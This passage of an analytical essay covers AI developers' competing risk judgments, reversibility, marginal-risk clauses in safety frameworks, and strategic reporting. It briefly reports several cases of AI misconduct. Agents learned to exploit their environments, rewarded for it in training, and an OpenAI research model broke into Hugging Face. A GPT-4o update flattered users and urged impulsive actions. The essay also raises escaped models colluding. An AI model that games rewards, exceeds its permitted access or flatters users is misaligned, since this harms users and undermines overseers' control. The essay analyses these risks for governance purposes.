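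Losses also add up when developers repeat a step. Suppose the step is always reversed, at a total loss of 0.3 each time, but all five developers then judge it afresh, having learned nothing from the failure. They take it 1.37 times on average before they all hold back, and the expected loss rises from 0.17 to 0.41. Real developers would probably learn something from watching a rival fail.

### The value of keeping a choice open

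If a step is permanent, a developer should also consider what it might learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced this idea for decisions about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A planner who waits can learn more and still choose whether to build, but cannot restore the land after building on it.

Let a be the future benefit of preserved land and b the future benefit of developed land, both uncertain today. A planner that must decide today gets the larger of the two averages. A planner that decides after learning a and b gets the larger of the two every time. The difference is the option value:

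E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b]).

It is never negative, because a planner that learns more can always ignore what it has learned.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, work through a partly hypothetical case from Mexico, where a perennial wild relative of corn grows in a remote mountain region. Developing the land has expected future benefits of $3.1 billion, compared with only $0.8 billion for preserving it. But preserving it for now keeps open the chance that the plant will lead to a cheaper crop, an option worth $328 million. So the planner should develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million.

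The same reasoning gives a higher threshold for a permanent step in AI. Suppose a step is worth either +1 or −1, and a developer who waits would learn which but lose a tenth of the benefit of a good step. If p is the chance that the step is good, the expected value is 2p − 1 for acting now and 0.9p for waiting. The developer should act now only if p is above about 91%.

| Type of step | No chance to learn by waiting | Waiting costs 10% of the benefit | Waiting costs 50% of the benefit |
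|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 50% | 91% | 67% |
| Reversible, with an average cost of 0.37 if bad | 27% | 79% | 43% |

Waiting can be worthwhile even for a reversible step, if the developer loses little by waiting and learns enough. For a permanent step, the best threshold for acting can be calculated in the model with graded estimates, where values and errors both have a spread of 1. If waiting would reveal the step's true value but lose 10% of it, a lone developer should act at once only if its estimate exceeds about 1.27. If all five developers used that threshold, the chance that someone immediately takes a step worth −1 would fall from 57.8% to 5.6%, even if none of them considered what the others' restraint implied.

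If a step has the same value whoever takes it, the risk that a rival acts first makes waiting less valuable on average, but it doesn't make acting immediately the better choice. A developer's decision to wait matters only when its rivals also wait, and in that case the option to act later keeps its full value. Acting immediately can be the better choice for a developer with a private stake, such as a company that may lose its customers if it waits.

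### When only a trial can teach

Waiting has an option value only if information arrives without anyone taking the step. Two 1984 articles objected that sometimes it doesn't, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But biologists can study a wild plant without anyone building on its habitat, and Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental decisions were more like this. They added that even when learning requires a trial, it matters how large the trial has to be.

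Gans (2024) applies the objection to AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods, and wider adoption in the first period is more likely to reveal any harm. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI also does damage of 2 per period, and second-period results count for 90% as much as first-period ones. Without learning, the planner should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below 50%. If adoption reveals whether AI is harmful and can be reversed, the limit rises to about 66%, because the planner can stop harmful AI after one period but benefit from harmless AI in both.

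If adoption is permanent, immediate full adoption makes sense only when the chance of harm is below about 34%. Between about 34% and 55%, the planner should start with partial adoption, at half scale if the chance is 50%. So a limited trial can be justified even when a step is permanent, as long as the step can be taken partially.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) concludes more cautiously that adoption should be gradual, because in its model society learns about the risks as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning and assumes that a technology cannot be scaled back. The company in its model may know more than the regulator and may bear too little of the harm. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how much the technology can grow in each period and revising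 the cap as evidence arrives. A company that stays below the cap does so to keep its options open in case of bad news, which also benefits the public.

Sometimes a developer can run a trial before the step becomes permanent. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator decide whether an AI system can be released immediately or must first go through a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to approve or withdraw the system. If the developer shares those results, one trial can inform all five companies.

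A permanent loss of human control over AI cannot be tested this way, because nobody could use the lesson. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its normal development path later. Because computing power keeps growing, the delayed development needs a smaller share of it, which leaves more for safety. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

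Gan took the scenario's numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Safety research might also be more productive on later, stronger models, which favors pausing later, but a later pause cannot prevent a catastrophe that happens before it starts.

### How far AI actions can be undone

The actions that people describe as "the step" in AI differ greatly in how far a developer can reverse them.

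| Action | What the developer can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted release, where the model runs on the developer's computers | It can change, restrict or withdraw the model | Harm that users have already suffered or caused |
| Internal use | It can stop using the model | Code and research the model has produced, and any damage outside the company |
| Training | It can stop the run or delete the model | The money spent, what the staff learned, and any damage during the run |
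| Publishing a method | It can retract the paper | What readers know |
| Open release of model weights | It can delete its own copy | Everyone else's copies |
| Loss of control of a model | Possibly nothing | Possibly everything the model does afterwards |

A company can quickly reverse a hosted release, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

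This case partly supports Gans, because full release revealed a problem that earlier checks had missed. OpenAI's tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so a limited trial was not enough. But some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no test for excessive flattery. A more careful company might have found the problem without releasing the update.

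Anthropic withdrew two hosted models even faster, though not by choice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the company disabled all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 late on 12 June 2026, after the government barred it from giving foreigners access. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and according to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available worldwide again the next day. If the order was a mistake, it was fairly easy to reverse.

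Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that an open release cannot be recalled in this way, because anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and redistribute the file. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. Although the researchers noticed their mistake quickly, they could not undo the release.

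Google could undo only part of its release of Gemma, an open-weight model. In November 2025 it removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Gemma produced a false claim about Senator Marsha Blackburn. Developers could still use the model, and Blackburn (2025) objected in a letter to Google that they had already built its weights into hundreds of applications and that more than 200 million people had downloaded it. She doesn't explain in the letter how she arrived at the download figure.

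### Pausing after the Hugging Face breach

Training and internal use may be harder to reverse than they look, even though the model never leaves the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible. During one earlier training run, agents had increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools failed, and in some cases the training had rewarded them for it. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened. A company that watches its models can therefore still have a low chance of noticing harm in time.

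OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it restored this work piece by piece. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, of its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), and some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

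The company says these changes caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The changes also show how a developer can make later mistakes easier to reverse. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

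If reversal limits the loss to 0.3 in the five-developer example, raising the chance of reversal from 50% to 90% lowers the expected loss by 0.16. Monitoring that makes this difference is therefore worth up to 0.16 per step considered. It would be worth nothing for an open release, because the developer could see the harm but not reverse the release.

### Starting takes one developer, stopping takes all

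OpenAI could pause its own training but not anyone else's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. A single developer can start a dangerous practice, but ending it requires every developer that has adopted it to stop.

Suppose the practice is worth −1 and each developer reconsiders it with a fresh, independent error. There is then only a 42% chance that all five judge that they should stop. The chance that a majority favours stopping is 96.9%, but the practice continues if even one developer disagrees.

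People don't usually reconsider a decision from scratch. If a developer's old and new errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the practice began because at least one developer favoured it, the chance that all five now want to stop falls to 33%. Private stakes also make stopping harder, because by then a developer may have customers and staff who depend on the practice. If continuing is worth an extra 0.5 to each developer, the chance that all five choose to stop is only 16%, even when their new errors are independent of their old ones.

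Even a unanimous decision to stop may not last, because any developer can restart the practice after a later review. If a binding agreement ended the practice for good the first time all five developers wanted to stop, the practice would end within five reviews 93.5% of the time, even with new errors at each review. The agreement would be unlikely to end a good practice, because all five would want to stop a practice worth +1 only about once in ten thousand reviews.

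Scientists have managed a general stop before. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a large group of American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. A pause of less than a year with a meeting at the end is easier to accept than a permanent ban, and the microbiologists had no products on the market.

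Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to unilaterally stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now argues in its policy that a lone pause could make the world less safe. In the simple model, one developer's pause can never have that effect, because the step is equally harmful whoever takes it, so Anthropic's argument works only if it matters which companies keep going.

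## When the result depends on who takes the step

AI development may be safer in some companies' hands than in others'. The model can allow for this by replacing the single true value V* with a separate value Vᵢ for the step taken by each developer i.

If the result depends on who takes the step, each project can add its own danger, so the number of projects matters even if nobody misjudges anything. A developer can also compare its step with the one a rival would otherwise take, and it can misjudge which is better.

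### Several projects, several risks

Suppose each of five AI projects carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%. If the risk comes entirely from something the projects share, such as a training method that is either safe or not, either all of them fail or none do, and the chance of at least one catastrophe stays at 5%.

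| Source of each project's 5% risk | One project | Two projects | Five projects | Twenty projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 5% | 9.8% | 22.6% | 64.2% |
| About half shared | 5% | 7.4% | 14.4% | 42.0% |
| Entirely shared | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The risk in the top row grows with the number of developers, as it does under the unilateralist's curse, but for a different reason. Each project is like a draw from an urn in which one ball in twenty is a disaster. Five draws are more dangerous than one even if every developer knows what the urn contains. The curse comes from differences in what developers believe, so it would disappear if they all knew the step's true value. In the urn case, better information would reduce the risk only if it led at least one developer not to draw.

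If every draw had to give the same result, as in the bottom row, it would matter only whether anyone draws. This is the case in the simple model, where the most optimistic developer decides whether that happens.

In the five-developer example, a second developer that takes the step adds no further harm, so the expected loss is 0.58. If each developer's step did a separate harm of 1, the expected loss would be 0.79, the average number of developers that wrongly proceed. Correlated errors would no longer reduce the loss, because they leave that average unchanged. A company that renounced the step would prevent an expected harm of 0.16, twice as much as in the simple model.

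The AI researcher David Scott Krueger relies on a similar count in *Marginal risk is BS*. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, such as the models competitors have already released. Krueger reasoned that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should still be a third to a tenth of the total. A reduction of that size would hardly make an unacceptable risk of extinction acceptable.

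A reader objected with an example in which three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI capable of killing everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of making it safe enough not to. The first to build one determines the outcome for everyone. The risk of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

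Krueger accepted the point and added a footnote. Krueger's simple count overstates marginal risk because one catastrophe is enough and because developers use similar technology, so their risks are correlated. But more developers also mean more competition, which may lead them all to take greater risks. The count is more accurate when risks are small. With three independent risks of 5%, the third project adds 4.5 percentage points, close to a third of the 14.3% total.

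### Going first to stop a more dangerous rival

In the reader's example, all three developers are equally dangerous. Suppose instead that a developer's model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, its rival's carries 20%, and whichever model is built first determines the outcome. If the rival is certain to go ahead, the developer halves the risk by going first, so that is the better choice even though it looks harmful in isolation.

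Let r be the developer's own risk, R the rival's risk, and q the chance that the rival goes ahead if the developer waits. Going first lowers the total risk by

qR − r.

If a developer's risk is 10% and its rival's is 20%, the developer gains by going first only if the rival is more than 50% likely to go ahead. In the five-developer example, the chance that at least one of four rivals proceeds is 49.9%. A developer with half its rivals' risk would therefore gain nothing by going first, even if it were right about being safer.

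If a catastrophe would do harm L, going first is worth (qR − r)L. When qR is greater than r, a larger L gives the developer more reason to hurry. This happens in the two-developer race that some writers also call the "unilateralist's curse".

Hurrying can also erase the safety advantage that justified it. If the safer developer must skip tests to arrive first, and its risk rises from 10% to its rival's 20%, the world gains nothing when it wins. Caution depends partly on how a company acts, so a cautious company that matches a careless rival's pace may soon be no more cautious than the rival.

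### When every developer thinks it is the safest

If all five developers go ahead because each believes it is the safest, at least four are wrong, unless some are tied for safest.

Suppose that going ahead early causes a harm of 1 because it leaves less time for safety work. It is then worthwhile only for a developer whose safety advantage over its rivals exceeds 1. If the five are equally safe, going early has a value of −1 whoever does it. If each also misjudges its own advantage by an independent error with a spread of 1, at least one goes early 57.8% of the time. This is the curse again, but now the outcome depends on the developer that most overestimates its own safety advantage.

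Some shared errors offer no protection in this version. A developer that underrates the danger of AI in general does so for both its own models and its rivals', so the error cancels out when it compares them. An error about its own advantage does not cancel out, and if each of the five developers overrates its advantage by 0.5 on average, the chance that at least one goes early rises to 84.2%.

A small bias of this kind can produce many conflicting claims. Suppose five equally safe developers each estimate the safety of all five, with independent errors. Without bias, each ranks itself first 20% of the time, and two or more do so 26% of the time. If each overrates its own safety by one standard deviation of the errors, those figures rise to 49% and 80%.

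Comparing developers' estimates can reveal this bias, though not a danger that every developer underrates. If two companies each claim to be the safest, at least one is mistaken, and outside ratings may help settle which. The two ratings of companies' safety practices described earlier both rank Anthropic first, so it has better grounds for the claim than its rivals. However, those ratings cover policies and testing, not the risk of a particular model.

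A careful developer would discount its own apparent advantage. If the real differences between developers are about as large as the errors in judging them, it should roughly halve the gap it estimates. A developer that puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 20% should then use 12.5% and 17.5%. It should go first only if the rival is more than 71% likely to go ahead, compared with 50% before the correction.

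### Anthropic's conditional commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It argued that the combined risk from all developers affects the public, and that one company cannot control this risk. Anthropic fears that if it paused while careless rivals continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

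Williams and Freund describe a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to reach that finding. This is a good argument against the old policy whatever one thinks of Anthropic's rivals, because it concerns the honesty of the company's own estimates.

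The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, but protecting model weights from theft by the most capable states is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on its competitors.

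| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes |
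| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" is a demanding condition, because it refers to Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

The first two commitments make sense in terms of qR − r. When Anthropic has a clear lead, q is close to zero, so Anthropic loses little by waiting. When its competitors are careful, R is low, so Anthropic has little to gain by beating them with a more dangerous model. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

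The second commitment applies only if every relevant competitor is careful, so a single careless one is enough to void it. If each of four competitors independently has an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are careful is only 41%. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each of them.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026 and kept all three commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances it considers appropriate, so the commitments set a minimum. A company that is free to pause can still pause when it should in a close race, but its rivals can't rely on it to do so.

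### Whether conditional promises can work

Conditional promises can help if each developer would rather hold back as long as its rivals do. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Replying to a reader, Krueger suggested that very large risks create a stag hunt, because no developer would want to take an 80% risk of extinction even if it considered only its own interests.

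The developer that puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 20% is in a stag hunt if it cares only about avoiding a catastrophe. The table shows that developer's estimate of the total risk, assuming that each is equally likely to arrive first if both go ahead.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0% | 20% |
| Developer goes ahead | 10% | 15% |

The developer prefers to do whatever its rival does, whether that is holding back or going ahead. If the rival sees the situation in the same way, believing that it is the safer one, there are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both go ahead. Both might go ahead just because each expects the other to, and believable promises from both to hold back would be enough to stop them. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each developer gains by breaking such a promise, so the promise needs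 enforcement.

Both kinds of developer may exist at once. A company with a large private stake could describe its situation as a stag hunt when its incentives are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's conditions partly guard against this because they require evidence of what competitors have done, not just what they have promised.

The starting point of a conditional promise matters too. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy already let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a rival crossed one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Under that policy, though, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and would lower them only if rivals failed to match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will add the stronger ones only if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

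Suppose that all of Anthropic's rivals are careful, but that Anthropic has only a 50% chance of finding good evidence of this. Under the old arrangement, it would keep its strong safeguards whether or not it found the evidence. Under the new one, it would adopt them only if it found the evidence, so only half the time. If a rival were careless instead, the old arrangement would sometimes leave Anthropic with expensive safeguards that others lacked, which the company considers a serious drawback.

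Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risk. They became more positive after studying it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued its new public reports on overall risk. They point out that Anthropic gave up a promise about the future without weakening any safeguard it already had.

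They still think Anthropic could have committed to more, such as a minimum level of spending or staffing for its safety goals. They also argue that a company that considers collective action the main problem should push harder for regulation. Finally, they worry that some of the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

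OpenAI added a similar provision to its safety framework in April 2025. The marginal risk section of *Preparedness Framework v2* lets the company lower its requirements if another developer creates or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a system would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it.

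To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

This clause may change, because OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Most of the framework dates from December 2023, and OpenAI said the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity.

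Anthropic checks its own use of such arguments differently. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. The company must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. It promises to admit when its models pose a large risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

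### Rivals' models as a baseline

Developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI also used rivals as a baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks did so explicitly or implicitly.

| Company | Comparison in its framework as of October 2025 |
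|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It might lower its safeguards under the conditions in its marginal-risk clause |
| Google DeepMind | It might lower its security if public models with similar abilities had weaker security |
| Meta | A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
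| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Williams and colleagues think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure absolute risk well, but they object to the choice of baseline. A company could instead compare its model with the abilities of human experts, its own previous model, or the models available in a fixed year such as 2023, so that the baseline doesn't change when a competitor becomes careless.

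Other industries seldom excuse lower standards by pointing to a worse competitor. The brief's example is an airline that asks a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a rival has caused more deaths. European transport regulation instead compares a new system with the existing state of the art and requires it to be at least as safe overall.

Suppose two companies each release a model that could help someone carry out the same catastrophic attack. Under Meta's test, taken literally, neither model is critical because the attack would still be possible with only the other, even though the world would be safer if neither had been released. Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but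 some courts would hold all five liable.

### When weaker safeguards add to the total risk

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to lower its safeguards to a rival's level has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that the change would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Rivals' secrecy makes the first two hard to check. The third depends on how the dangers from different models combine.

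Suppose a company's safeguards leave a 1% risk of catastrophe, while a rival's weaker ones leave 5%. The company then lowers its safeguards to the rival's level.

| How the dangers combine | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the more dangerous model matters | 5% | 5% |
| Each model can cause its own catastrophe | 5.95% | 9.75% |
| The first model to arrive settles the outcome, and each is equally likely to be first | 3% | 5% |

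The companies' justification works only in the top row. Deliberate misuse comes closest to fitting that row, since a terrorist who can use a rival's unguarded model may not need another. But the terrorist must know that the dangerous model exists and be able to switch to it easily, and Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. They think it even less likely that two models together give an attacker no more help than one, because models with different strengths can complement each other.

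The number of accidents grows with the number of users. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each, and serious harm affects one in a million users at the company with weak safeguards and one in ten million at the company with strong ones. If the second company weakens its safeguards to match the first, the number of people harmed rises from 110 to 200. Harm to users' mental health and harm from bad medical advice probably grow with the number of users in this way.

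Loss of control fits the middle row. In the brief's example, two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping control could double the risk. Escaped models might also exchange code or strategies, which would make them more dangerous together than the sum of their separate dangers.

The bottom row shows a tension between two arguments a company may make by comparing itself with its rivals. It may say that it must stay in the race because it is safer than the others, and that it can relax its safeguards because the others are less safe. But once it has lowered its safeguards to their level, the world no longer benefits from it arriving first. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer preserves some of that benefit, though OpenAI could keep the promise by being only very slightly more protective.

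### How standards could erode

Suppose that one of the three facts is false, and that a company judges each correctly 84.1% of the time, with independent errors. The company then has an 11.2% chance of wrongly concluding that it can lower its safeguards. Among five such companies, the chance that at least one does so is 45%. The others can then point to a real example of weaker safeguards.

Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could set off a rapid race to the bottom in this way. They add that companies may overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors', particularly under commercial pressure.

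OpenAI's condition would prevent such a race if companies judged one another accurately, because no company could become less protective than the one it was reacting to. It fails if they exaggerate one another's carelessness. Suppose two companies each start with a risk of 1% and take turns reacting. Each believes the other's risk is twice its true level and sets its own a tenth below that estimate, so each always believes it is the safer of the two. The first company moves to 1.8%, the second moves to 3.24%, and the fifth move brings the first company to about 19%.

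Standards can also erode slowly without anyone making a mistake. If each company regards a risk one-tenth higher than that of the last rival's model as negligible, 25 releases are enough to raise the risk from 1% to 10.8%. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. A single company that compares each model only with its own last one can drift the same way, but here the increases come faster because five companies take turns.

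Krueger makes the same complaint about small steps. A company can reduce the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps without slowing its overall pace. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%. A limit on how fast marginal risk may rise would deal with this, but Krueger has not seen anyone propose one. To keep the whole industry within such a limit, companies would have to divide it among themselves.

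Krueger also objects on moral grounds. If a biology laboratory has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, its conduct doesn't become acceptable because another laboratory is just as careless. One reader replied that people who work on advanced AI don't usually defend themselves this way, because they believe their own work makes a good future more likely. Krueger answered that the objection was to using marginal risk as an official standard, not to individuals' reasons for their work.

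Someone who improves safety at a leading company may lower the total risk even though the company's models raise it. This possibility justifies taking part only if the improvement is real, and it does not justify weaker safeguards. The person judging whether the improvement is real is usually the one who wants to take part.

A common standard would avoid much of this. OpenAI proposed one on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Under a common rule, a developer would have to judge only whether its own model was safe enough, not whether it was safer than everyone else's.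 But OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

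## Risk judgments that rivals cannot see or trust

A common standard like the one OpenAI proposed would require evidence that rivals accept, as would the other ways of correcting for the curse. Developers that average their estimates need honest estimates from one another. A developer that raises its threshold needs to know whether its rivals held back because of doubt or for another reason. Conditional promises depend on what a company can find out about its competitors, and Anthropic admits in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its own promises applies.

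### Agreement and common knowledge

Robert Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two rational people start from the same prior beliefs and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

The theorem works because an opinion carries information about the evidence behind it. Suppose that true values and errors both have a spread of 1, and that five developers' estimates of a step are 0.8, −0.9, −1.2, −1.5 and −2.2. The most optimistic developer, using only its own evidence, expects the step to be worth 0.4, because it should weight its estimate and its neutral prior belief equally. If all five honestly announce what they expect, each can work out the others' estimates. All five then expect the step to be worth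 −0.83, so none of them goes ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues considered this as a cure for the curse but doubted it would work in practice. People don't share the same prior beliefs, and making everyone's honest estimate common knowledge is about as hard as sharing the underlying data.

Developers can also agree on a risk estimate without using all their evidence. Suppose two companies use the same training method and each runs a different test on it. Each result is equally likely to be high or low, regardless of the other, and the method is dangerous if the results differ and safe if they match. Whatever its own test shows, each company puts the chance of danger at 50%. Sharing these matching estimates teaches them nothing, but comparing their test results would show whether the method is dangerous. Developers may therefore need to share test results as well as conclusions.

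### Reading silence and releases

When developers don't announce their judgments, each has to infer the others' judgments from what they do. Suppose a developer thinks a step is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1, before considering its own estimate. A rival following the naive rule holds back 84.1% of the time if the step is bad and 15.9% of the time if it is good. Seeing one such rival hold back therefore multiplies the odds that the step is bad by 5.3, and seeing four hold back multiplies them by about 790. The figures are very different for other kinds of rival.

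| Type of rival | Odds against the step after four hold back | Odds in favour after one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule, always able to act | 790 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| Threshold of 1.13, always able to act | 10 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| Naive rule, able to act half the time | 6.4 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| Naive rule with a private stake of 1, always able to act | 233,000 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Rivals' inaction can be overwhelming evidence against a step or fairly weak evidence, depending on their thresholds and whether they were ready to act. A developer that knows neither has to guess. A rival's release is just as ambiguous. In the simple model, there is nothing left to decide once a rival takes the step, but a real developer may soon face a similar step and treat the release as a sign that such steps are safe. That would be reasonable if the rival was careful, but an eager rival may release with very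 little confidence that the step is safe.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors who cannot communicate should go ahead only if they judge that a majority of those able to take the step would vote for it. This helps if developers can predict one another's views. But a developer with a neutral prior belief and an estimate above zero should expect most of its rivals' estimates to be above zero too. If it has no other evidence about them, it will go ahead in exactly the same cases as under the naive rule, and the chance of the harmful step in the five-developer example stays at 57.8%. Bostrom and colleagues accept that, for the rule to work, the actors most in favour must realise they are unusually optimistic.

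### Hidden judgments and strategic reports

A developer's risk judgment is hidden if rivals cannot see it. It is strategic if the developer chooses what to report for its effect on others. Disclosure is enough to stop a judgment from being hidden, but it can lead developers to report strategically.

A developer eager to proceed gains by reporting low risk, because regulators, customers and its own staff are then less likely to object, while a developer that wants its rivals to slow down gains by reporting high risk. A company with both motives can describe its own models as safe and the race as dangerous. Both claims may be true, but a rival can't tell from the claims alone. Even public-spirited developers have a reason to slant their reports if they disagree about how much risk the benefits justify.

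Honest reports don't have to be detailed to reduce the risk. When the five developers announce only whether they favour the step, and all follow the majority, the chance that they take a harmful step falls from 57.8% to 3.1%. If one developer always claims to favour the step, the chance rises to 12.1%. With two such developers it is 40.4%, and with three the step is always taken. If one developer instead always exaggerates the danger, the chance that the group misses a step worth +1 rises from 3.1% to 12.1%.

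A dishonest developer has more influence when the group pools numerical estimates than when it votes. If the group acts on the average of five estimates, one developer that overstates its own by 5 raises the average by 1, which increases the chance of the harmful step from 1.3% to 50%.

### How much an interested report can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from someone with different aims. Their model is known as cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing to make a report and nobody can check it.

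Let t be the danger of a new kind of AI system, on a scale from 0 (the safest that anyone considers possible) to 1 (the most dangerous), with all values equally likely. One developer knows t and sends a report to a rival, which then chooses a level of caution y. The rival wants y to equal t, but the sender wants it to equal t + b, where b is the gap between their aims. Each developer's loss is the square of the distance between y and the level it wants. If b is positive, the sender wants the rival to be more cautious than the rival wants to be.

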